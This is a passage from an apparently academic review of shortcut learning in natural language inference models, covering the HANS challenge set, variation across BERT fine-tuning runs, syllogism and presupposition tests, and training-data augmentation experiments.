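These are good arguments against a perfectly balanced training set, though Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help models generalise. The arguments are weaker against balanced tests. Niven and Kao's balanced test of argument comprehension was informative because models could no longer find the answer from the wording of the options alone. Gardner and colleagues' condition seems to me more useful as a rule for building tests than as a definition of what a model should not learn.

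### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two things that a feature can do. Its probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if we replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if we added the feature:

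PN = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Y(…) stands for the label after the change, and both values are averages over contexts. A director's name in a film review scores low on both and is irrelevant. If the premise describes a sum that compounds over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", a reader must know whether "not" is there to choose the label, so the word is necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Word overlap is similar, because swapping a shared word for an unrelated one usually destroys an entailment, but many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

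A model should ignore an irrelevant feature, but it has to use a necessary one in combination with others. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that all three labels were equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailments, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks added to the hypothesis, performance hardly varied. They explain that the two groups of pairs call for different knowledge. A model may need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" for a pair with high overlap, and that northern Canada is cold for one with low overlap. So a model can fail on a new kind of pair without having used a shortcut.

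The same caution applies to McCoy and colleagues' test. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of the test's non-entailments, which all have complete overlap, and on 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments from MNLI. A model that always equated overlap with entailment would have got the MNLI pairs wrong. Joshi and colleagues point out that the test's sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, but that can't be the whole explanation. The smaller version of BERT scored 82.5% on the MNLI pairs and 12.9% on McCoy and colleagues' pairs, far worse than guessing. Unfamiliar grammar alone would have made its answers erratic, but it consistently chose the answer that overlap suggests.

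### People disagree and take shortcuts too

Calling a model's answer wrong assumes that the pair has a right answer. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The annotators split 50 to 50 on another pair, about a person gliding with a parachute and "falling to safety".

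Models were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed on the label, but barely better than guessing where people disagreed. Many of the remaining errors on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes two sources of disagreement. People may agree that something is probable but differ over which label to give it, or they may interpret the sentences differently and each be sure of their answer, as with the boats that sank in the Pacific and the Atlantic.

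Human disagreement can explain very few model errors on simple sentence pairs, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge." For *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), three crowdworkers labelled 100 examples of each of 11 types of data. Their majority answer was right 97.55% of the time, and all three agreed on 91% of the examples.

People use shortcuts too. Schwartz and Stanovsky mention the common belief that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, which may arise because a country's biggest city is often its capital. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that NLI annotators justify their labels differently, and that some lean towards surface paraphrase while others use a wider range of reasoning. We wouldn't conclude that these people can't infer, so occasional use of a shortcut can't show that a model has learned no inference.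 But someone who names Istanbul is filling a gap in their knowledge, whereas a model that mixes up the actor and the judge does so even though its input contains the answer.

### Several kinds of inference under one label

Even people who reason carefully may apply different standards of inference. Gubelmann and colleagues divide deductively valid inferences into those that hold because of their form and those that hold because of their content. If all Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors, then all Germans are fingerprint collectors, and this holds whatever nouns we use. But "Peter is a bachelor" implies "Peter is unmarried" only because of what "bachelor" means. Defeasible inferences are looser. Wet streets are a good reason to think it has rained, but a cleaning crew may have just passed. The label for this example is therefore neutral by a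 deductive standard, but could be entailment by a defeasible one.

It isn't clear which standard the main datasets follow. In 2022, Gubelmann and colleagues judged that MNLI is defeasible in practice, but in 2024 Gubelmann and three co-authors concluded that SNLI and MNLI are best understood as aiming at deductive validity. According to *Distributed NLI* (2021), Christopher Manning argued in 2006 that the task should capture the inferences people make in practical settings, without a strict definition imposed from outside.

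Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, tried to recover the standard from a model's own answers. They compared three readings of entailment:

- The "if … then" of elementary logic is false only when the premise is true and the hypothesis false. This can't be what NLI means, because every pair would then be an entailment or a contradiction, with no room for neutral.
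- On the strict reading, the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true.
- The third reading adds that the premise itself must be possible, as the caption of a real photograph is.

The last two readings differ on what happens when we swap the premise and hypothesis of a contradiction. On the strict reading, the swapped pair must also be a contradiction. On the third reading, it can be either a contradiction or neutral. A RoBERTa-based model trained mainly on SNLI labelled 79.5% of such swapped pairs as contradictions, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailments. Blanck and colleagues take this as evidence for the third reading, but the evidence is weak because that reading allows "neutral" here only if the original hypothesis describes something impossible, and few SNLI hypotheses do. They inspected 50 of the pairs labelled neutral and found that half had an awkward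 reference, with "the man" in the premise and "a man" in the hypothesis.

Their results on chains of sentences are more revealing. If a entails b and b entails c, then a should entail c, and the model predicted this in 96.8% of cases. If a entails b and b contradicts c, then a should contradict c, and the model predicted this in 98.3%. But when a was neutral towards b, so that neither conclusion followed, the model still predicted entailment in 59.0% of cases where b entailed c, and contradiction in 87.1% of cases where b contradicted c. Changing the premise from one that entailed b to one that was neutral towards it therefore lowered the rate by 38 points for entailment and only 11 for contradiction. Some of the predictions in the neutral cases may be correct, since a can entail or contradict c for other reasons. Still, hypotheses that contradicted b tended to keep that label when paired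 with a, as they would if the model were responding to cues in the hypothesis.

### If the difference is one of degree

A quick, simple rule can be valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no linked points match. If the network contains a loop with an odd number of points, a theorem guarantees that the answer is "no". Arkoudas and Batzoglou see nothing wrong with such shortcuts in practice, although the shortcuts make it harder to test whether a model can reason without remembered results. This report doesn't count the odd-loop rule as a shortcut, because it never fails.

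Most rules that a model could learn from MNLI fall between this and pure accident. The overlap heuristic works for many ordinary sentences and fails for many passives. A rule that also took account of who did what to whom would work for more sentences, but might still fail for those containing "probably". Joshi and colleagues treat spuriousness as a matter of degree, defining it as 1 − PS, and they admit that, taken strictly, nearly every feature in language is spurious to some degree. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning*, likewise describe the inference that these systems learn as much narrower than human reasoning.

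If that is right, "the model learned a shortcut" and "the model learned part of inference" can describe the same rule. A failure on syllogisms or passives doesn't show that a model learned nothing of the task. But almost any rule counts as partial inference if people can choose the domain after seeing where the rule works. Supporters of either description have to name the domain first, then check how often the rule is right there when the obvious cue points to the wrong answer.

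Some shortcuts differ in kind from inference. A model that answers "neutral" because of two exclamation marks has learned no part of inference, and neither has one that never uses the premise, however high it scores. A model that handles "not" correctly except in double negatives has learned a good deal about negation, far more than one that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", but the two would give the same answers wherever annotators had used "not" only to contradict.

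## Challenge sets on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A challenge set contains sentence pairs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Because the sentences are intact rather than scrambled, each pair has a correct label. The best-known example for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the set of sentences about actors and judges that McCoy and colleagues built to detect whether models use the lexical overlap heuristic or two narrower versions of it.

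### Three heuristics and thirty templates

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis | Pair on which it is wrong | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
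| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the cases counted under one are also counted under those above it. All three often give the right answer. For instance, "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the rules seldom fail on MNLI. When a hypothesis in the training set uses only words from its premise, the label is entailment 89% of the time. A model could handle 133 of the 261 counterexamples by learning, as a second shortcut, to answer "contradiction" when only the premise is negated, as in "I don't care" and "I care". That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of 392,702, as evidence against the word-overlap rule. In one, the premise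 is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis makes accuracy the subcategory.

For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. One template combines two nouns, a preposition and a verb to produce pairs such as the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". Pairs written for a broader heuristic never fit a narrower one, so a model's scores on the three heuristics can differ.

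They also controlled the vocabulary. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student. Every verb also occurs at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern that the templates require. Otherwise, a model might have seen "believe" only in phrases like "I believed the man", and it would be unfair to expect it to understand "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer".

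HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because the choice between them can be unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" does not rule out "The actor helped the judge", so the second sentence is strictly neutral. But the first suggests that the help went one way, and an MNLI annotator could reasonably have chosen contradiction. The model still chooses among three labels, and either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. Merging the labels before training made little difference to the results.

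### What the models and the people answered

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and trained three older kinds of network on the same data. One ignores word order, another processes the words in sequence, and the third, SPINN, receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. All four correctly labeled nearly all the entailments in HANS. On the non-entailments, most scores were below 10%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%. BERT averaged 16% on the overlap templates, 4% on the subsequence templates and 16% on the constituent templates.

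Scores this far below 50% again point to a consistent preference for "entailment" rather than random guessing. The models don't show that preference on MNLI, so something about the HANS pairs must trigger it, and word overlap is the obvious candidate. HANS alone can't confirm this because every pair in it has complete word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" for any two sufficiently similar sentences would get the same score.

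BERT did not always follow the overlap heuristic. It was right on 39% of the conjunction examples, recognising for example that "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", but on 0% of the examples that simply swapped subject and object. About half the time, it recognised that a clause introduced by "if" or "unless" need not be true. It never recognised that the main clause of such a sentence need not be true either, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned". A crude rule that "unless" cancels an entailment would have given the right answer for both clauses, so BERT had learned something more specific, though not enough to interpret the sentence.

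People found HANS harder than MNLI too. On a sample of HANS pairs, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman reported for MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS pairs. Some of the constructions are known to mislead readers. In an older experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

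But the crowdworkers' errors did not follow the heuristics. They were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments. McCoy and colleagues had excluded another 105 people for failing at least one of ten control questions, but this can't explain why the two accuracies were similar, because someone relying on word overlap could have passed all ten. Half of the controls repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and the other half negated it, adding words that the premise lacked.

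McCoy and colleagues blamed MNLI for most of these failures, but they did not think the data explained everything. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised the scores sharply. However, SPINN did better than the other two older networks on the subsequence and constituent templates, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics. SPINN could use that evidence because its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others that also fit the training data, favours grammatical structure.

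### One BERT, a hundred fine-tuning runs

Those BERT scores come from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the procedure 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same MNLI pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the random starting weights of the small layer that produces the label.

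The 100 runs performed similarly on MNLI, all scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the development pairs. Every run was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

On HANS, the runs' average accuracy on the overlap templates whose correct answer is non-entailment ranged from 5% to 55%. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the original run and the 100 new ones on some of the non-entailment templates.

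| Construction | Example premise / hypothesis | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Preposition | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
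| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Noun next to the verb | "The managers near the scientist shouted" / "The scientist shouted" | 6 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Clause after "unless" | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 50 | 14 | 41 | 70 |
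| Main clause beside "unless" | "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" / "The doctors resigned" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The original 0% on subject–object swaps was the bottom of a very wide range, so BERT does not always ignore who did what to whom after training on MNLI. But the 0% on passives was typical, since no run got more than 4% of them right. The broader finding also holds. Averaged over the 100 runs, accuracy on the non-entailments was 28% for the overlap templates, 5% for the subsequence templates and 13% for the constituent templates.

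Two BERT runs with the same MNLI score can treat subject–object swaps quite differently. Several rules must therefore fit MNLI about equally well, and training on it doesn't lead BERT to one in particular. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally good solutions, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. They note that people, by contrast, end up with similar grammars even though they hear different sentences as children.

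The variation also limits what a single run can say about an architecture. On subject–object swaps the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. Suppose that two architectures are equally good on average and vary this much, and that a researcher fine-tunes each of them n times and compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

17 × √(2/n)

With one run of each, this is 24 points, so a gap of 20 or 30 points would be unremarkable. With ten runs of each, it falls to about 8 points. Even the 100 runs cover only one pre-trained BERT. A claim about the architecture would require repeating the pre-training as well, which McCoy and colleagues suspect would make the results vary even more.

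### How 30,000 pairs can be worth 130

Results also vary between training runs for models other than BERT and on challenge sets other than HANS. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and tested them on a range of NLI challenge sets. Every model's results on SNLI and MNLI were stable, but on a test of numerical reasoning the best and worst runs differed by ten points. Adjusted for test-set size, the larger RoBERTa's standard deviation on that test was 27 times its standard deviation on MNLI. On HANS, the standard deviation was 10 times the MNLI figure for the larger RoBERTa and 18 times for the larger BERT.

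Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to similarities between test items. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model answers item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a test with N items, the variance of the accuracy between runs is

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first term is the variance that would remain if the answers changed independently. The second is the variance from answers changing together. For BERT on MNLI, the square roots of the two terms are similar, at 0.18 and 0.16 percentage points. On HANS, they are 0.10 and 1.51. When a new run gets one pair from a template right, it tends to get the others right too.

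The total standard deviation on HANS is therefore about 15 times what independent answers would produce, and the variance about 230 times. The 30,000 pairs measure BERT's performance from run to run only about as precisely as 130 unrelated pairs would. Generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly improve that precision.

Choosing the best model by its MNLI score doesn't help either, because accuracy on MNLI is only weakly related to accuracy on most challenge sets during training. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of the challenge set to choose the best checkpoint from each run, then tested on the rest. This raised BERT's average on HANS from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51. They recommend reporting several runs and both parts of the variance, and building challenge sets with more varied sentences. In their experiments, results were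 more stable on sets drawn from real text than on sets generated by rules.

### Syllogisms and presuppositions

HANS mostly tests grammar. To test logical words such as "all", "some" and "no", Gubelmann and colleagues took 12 of Aristotle's valid syllogisms and wrote 12 similar patterns that are contradictions and 12 that are neutral. The patterns differ only slightly. For example, if all Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers collect fingerprints, then all Germans collect fingerprints. Changing "all Germans" to "no Germans" in the conclusion produces a contradiction. If only some childcare workers collect fingerprints, the original conclusion becomes neutral. The researchers filled the 36 patterns with every combination of 15 nationalities, 15 occupations and 15 hobbies, which gives 36 × 15³ = 121,500 items.

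They tested seven transformers that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, in some cases together with SNLI. The models scored 81% to 89% on MNLI. On the syllogisms, they did well on entailments and contradictions but very badly on neutral items. A large model called BART, for example, got 95% of the entailments, 83% of the contradictions and 7% of the neutral items right, and no model got more than 10% of the neutral items right. The best overall score was 65%, from one of the smallest models. A model that got every entailment and contradiction right and every neutral item wrong would have scored 67%.

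Gubelmann and colleagues looked through the answers and noticed a cue that would explain these results. The models tended to answer "entailment" if the premise and hypothesis matched in their use of "some" and of negation, and "contradiction" if only one contained such a word. This rule usually gives the right label for the valid and contradictory patterns, but it never gives "neutral". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers drew it from the same answers it is meant to explain and did not test it on new patterns. They did rule out national stereotypes as an explanation, since accuracy did not depend on which nationality had which job or hobby.

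They then fine-tuned two of the models on 110,000 of the syllogisms. Both scored 100% on a test made up only of neutral syllogisms held back from training, while their accuracy on MNLI fell to 72% and 38%. The researchers conclude that training helps but that the models struggle to combine the two kinds of inference. The 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that answered "neutral" to everything would also have scored 100% on this test, and it would have got about a third of MNLI right.

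Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, studied presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" presupposes that Rose has a drawing. Kabbara and Cheung fine-tuned the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on ImpPres, an existing dataset of such inferences. On its pairs about possessions, BERT correctly labeled 99% of the entailments and contradictions but only 31.5% of the neutral pairs.

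Kabbara and Cheung then deleted the possession from each premise, leaving sentences like "Rose stunned the audience", which made every label neutral. BERT's score fell from 70.6% on the original pairs to 62.4% on the altered ones, and RoBERTa's fell from 64.8% to 35.2%. Kabbara and Cheung take the drops as a sign that the models missed the deletion.

BERT's individual answers suggest a more mixed result. Of the 707 original pairs it had labelled as entailments, it kept that label for only four after the deletion, so it clearly responded to the missing possession. But it kept the label for 529 of the 941 pairs it had labelled as contradictions. Contradictory hypotheses in ImpPres are often negative sentences, such as "Susan doesn't write", so BERT may have relied on the negation and ignored the premise. In a sample from another part of the dataset, it correctly labelled every pair containing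 "no one" but only 53% of the rest.

### Are the tests fair?

There is some evidence of the same weakness in MNLI itself. Among the 526 development pairs that all 100 BERT runs got wrong, McCoy and colleagues found several contradictions with high word overlap. In one, a man leaves a mare called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis is that he borrows Whitebelly. Such examples matter because nobody writes sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", so errors on these tests alone may tell us little about ordinary text.

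Still, Joshi and colleagues found that even a BERT model that fails on HANS gets most such pairs in MNLI right. A HANS score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will make mistakes on ordinary sentences. It is better evidence of how the model handles a particular construction.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One HANS template pairs premises like "Probably the artists saw the authors" with hypotheses like "The artists saw the authors". Strictly, the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. But MNLI's annotators usually accepted a conclusion if there were good grounds for it, and "probably" implies good grounds. BERT's score of 8% on this template may partly reflect what it learned from their labels. So may its 22% on pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker".

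This defence doesn't work for subject–object swaps. "The senators mentioned the artist" gives no reason to think that the artist mentioned the senators. The non-entailment label is also correct under both readings of entailment that Blanck and colleagues found compatible with the three NLI labels, because the premise can be true while the hypothesis is false.

The results on neutral syllogisms are less secure. In conversation, "some childcare workers are fingerprint collectors" suggests that not all of them are. A crowdworker might then call "All Germans are fingerprint collectors" a contradiction, as the models did. That answer would have been correct under HANS's scoring, which merges neutral and contradiction into one label. Gubelmann and colleagues kept the labels separate and reported no human scores, so it's hard to know how much of the models' failure comes from this reading of "some".

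A deeper objection is that a challenge set may be unfair. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalisation is fair only if the training data is sufficient to support the generalisation. Roughly, a model should have seen each way of combining meanings applied to the kinds of phrase that the test combines. If it has only seen phrases like "behind the manager" attached to the object of a sentence, it would be unfair to test it on sentences where they are attached to the subject.

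That standard may be too strict. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) discusses three tasks from COGS, a benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The tasks require models to handle new sentence structures, and all three are unfair by this definition. The paper argues that models' poor results show only that these cases are harder, not that the tasks are badly posed. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the definition is a necessary or a sufficient condition for fairness.

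For HANS, the objection is strongest where the grammar is rare, as in "The senators paid in the office danced". McCoy and colleagues checked that MNLI contained the verbs in the right patterns, but not that it contained pairs showing what follows from such a sentence and what doesn't. The objection is much weaker for subject–object swaps, which use very simple sentences. BERT's pre-training text also ran to billions of words and so included nearly all of these constructions, though without NLI labels. One of the 100 runs got 66% of the swaps right, so training on MNLI gives a model some chance of learning to handle them, though it doesn't make this likely.

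Whether a test is unfair matters less if the question is only whether fine-tuning on MNLI produces a model that can draw inferences. A failure on passives then counts against the model even if the training data was inadequate. Gubelmann and colleagues defend their use of syllogisms by arguing that any system meant to cover all of NLI should handle valid inferences, and that students have learned logic from such examples for millennia. That is a good reason to include syllogisms in the task, but the students were taught with syllogisms and the models were not, so the comparison doesn't show that the models can't learn them.

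### Old failures and current models

Researchers can keep citing results like these long after the models have been replaced. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, argues that researchers have become so wary of hype that they often understate what language models can do. His main example comes from reading comprehension. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a standard test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, XLNet was scoring 69 on the altered passages, cutting the error rate by about half. Yet a 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

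This is partly because analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT. A reader of such papers will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a similar model from 2020, scored 96%.

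Bowman also warns against relying on absolute scores from test sets built by searching for a particular model's mistakes. Any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on a collection of its own errors, and a careful person could score zero on a collection of items where they disagreed with the majority. The warning applies to Adversarial NLI, whose annotators looked for hypotheses that BERT or RoBERTa would get wrong. It applies less to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues derived their templates from a prediction about which rules models would learn, and the results could have contradicted that prediction.

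He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. The original HANS paper does well by this standard because it names the version of BERT, then less than a year old, and says that the test targets heuristics.

Later work doesn't always do as well. In their 2025 abstract, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux list BERT and GPT-4 together among models that rely on shortcuts, but the paper they cite for this appeared in 2020, three years before GPT-4. BERT's syntactic heuristics are still a reasonable subject for their own study, which examines how shortcuts develop during training.

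Some newer models do far better, at least on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports tests of 14 language models on 160 syllogisms, with instructions worded several ways. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 99.6%. Five others scored below 70%, including a very small Llama model at 51.9%, which is about chance.

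These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Gubelmann and colleagues, because the models only had to classify whether a conclusion followed, without separating contradictions from neutral items. They refute the claim that transformers in general can't handle syllogisms. But these models were trained on much broader data than MNLI, so we can't tell from the results whether fine-tuning on MNLI would teach a model to handle syllogisms.

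## Experiments that change the training data

McCoy and colleagues attributed most of BERT's failures on HANS to the MNLI training data. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the training data but not the model. If a few hundred new examples fix a failure, the model could probably already represent the right rule, but the original data didn't favor that rule enough. If the failure persists, the model itself may be the cause.

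Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) named these explanations in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT learns grammar during pre-training, but MNLI has too few examples showing that grammar matters for the label. A small number of examples of one construction should then improve BERT's handling of others too. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT lacks the grammatical information, so it will need many examples of each construction, and training on one will do little for the rest.

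There is also a less flattering explanation for a cure, which is that the new examples taught the model a second shortcut.

### A quick cure can be another shortcut

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned the idea into a general method. They train a model on the original dataset, train it further on a small number of examples from a challenge set, and then test it on new examples of both kinds. If it does well on both, the original data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If accuracy on the original test falls, different rules seem to work on the two datasets, and the result is harder to interpret.

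They tried this on two of the older networks that McCoy and colleagues also tested. One challenge set adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, and another adds "and false is not true". Neither phrase changes the correct label, but both lower the networks' accuracy. After training on 100 extra examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, the network that processes words in sequence closed over 90% of the accuracy gap on both sets. Neither network improved much on misspelled words.

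On a set that requires arithmetic, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. The network probably did not learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, since Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules are enough to score over 80% on the set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The fix for "and true is true" may be just as shallow, since a network need only learn to ignore a fixed phrase.

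### Leaving templates out

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, using the same thirty templates as HANS. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The network that ignores word order still got only 26% of the overlap non-entailments right, as expected, because it can't learn distinctions that depend on word order, however much data it trains on.

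BERT could have reached 100% by memorising thirty patterns. To check, the researchers ran five more experiments, leaving six templates out of the added data each time and testing on those six. For seven constructions, they left out both a non-entailment template and a similar entailment template. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on each pair.

| Construction | MNLI only: non-entailment / entailment | With other templates added: non-entailment / entailment | Average before | Average after |
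|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition ("The judge behind the manager …") | 25 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 62.5 | 98.5 |
| Relative clause ("… the banker who the tourists saw") | 18 / 99 | 84 / 100 | 58.5 | 92 |
| "Probably" / "certainly" | 8 / 100 | 84 / 96 | 54 | 90 |
| "Or" / "and" between clauses | 1 / 100 | 44 / 100 | 50.5 | 72 |
| "Said that" / "remembered that" | 22 / 99 | 98 / 43 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| Main clause beside "unless" / "although" | 0 / 100 | 17 / 97 | 50 | 57 |
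| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50 / 100 | 100 / 3 | 75 | 51.5 |

A model that gives the same answer to both templates averages 50%. BERT did far better for prepositions, relative clauses and adverbs without having seen the templates. It learned to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently even though no added example contained that contrast.

In the last row, BERT correctly labelled every pair like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran" as non-entailment. But it also gave that label to 97% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", which it had labelled perfectly before. It had apparently learned to treat any clause in that position as not entailed, so its average on the two templates fell. Testing only the non-entailments would have made the problem look completely solved.

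Passives are the clearest case of a second shortcut. When all the passives in the added data were entailed, BERT got 0% of the non-entailed passives right. When they were all non-entailed, it got 0% of the entailed ones right, although it had scored 100% on them before. In both experiments, BERT gave every passive the label it had seen with passives in the added data.

The benefits also extended to sentences unlike those in HANS. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues built a test from comparatives, in which two descriptions swap places around a phrase such as "is not more nasty than". Training on the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences gained less because most HANS sentences are short. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the smaller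 differences may be due to chance, but the changes from 100% to 3% and from 25% to 97% are much too large for that.

### Four hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and made them from MNLI sentences. In their most successful method, they took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", used it as the premise, and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled every pair neutral. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, added each set to MNLI, and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version.

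Some of the labels are wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. Many of the sentences are also absurd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"). BERT could have learned to reject absurd hypotheses, but that would not have helped on HANS, which contains none.

Accuracy on the overlap non-entailments rose from 28% to 46% with 101 new pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. With 405 pairs, BERT's accuracy on the subject–object swaps in HANS had already risen from 19% to 100%. The largest set also raised accuracy on constructions that the new pairs did not contain, from 41% to 89% for prepositions and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so the gains depended on grammatical examples.

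Such a broad improvement from so few examples is good evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. But BERT's accuracy on the overlap entailments fell from 96% to 77%, and its total HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. BERT also still largely followed the heuristics about unbroken runs of words and grammatical units, scoring 23% and 18% on the non-entailment cases.

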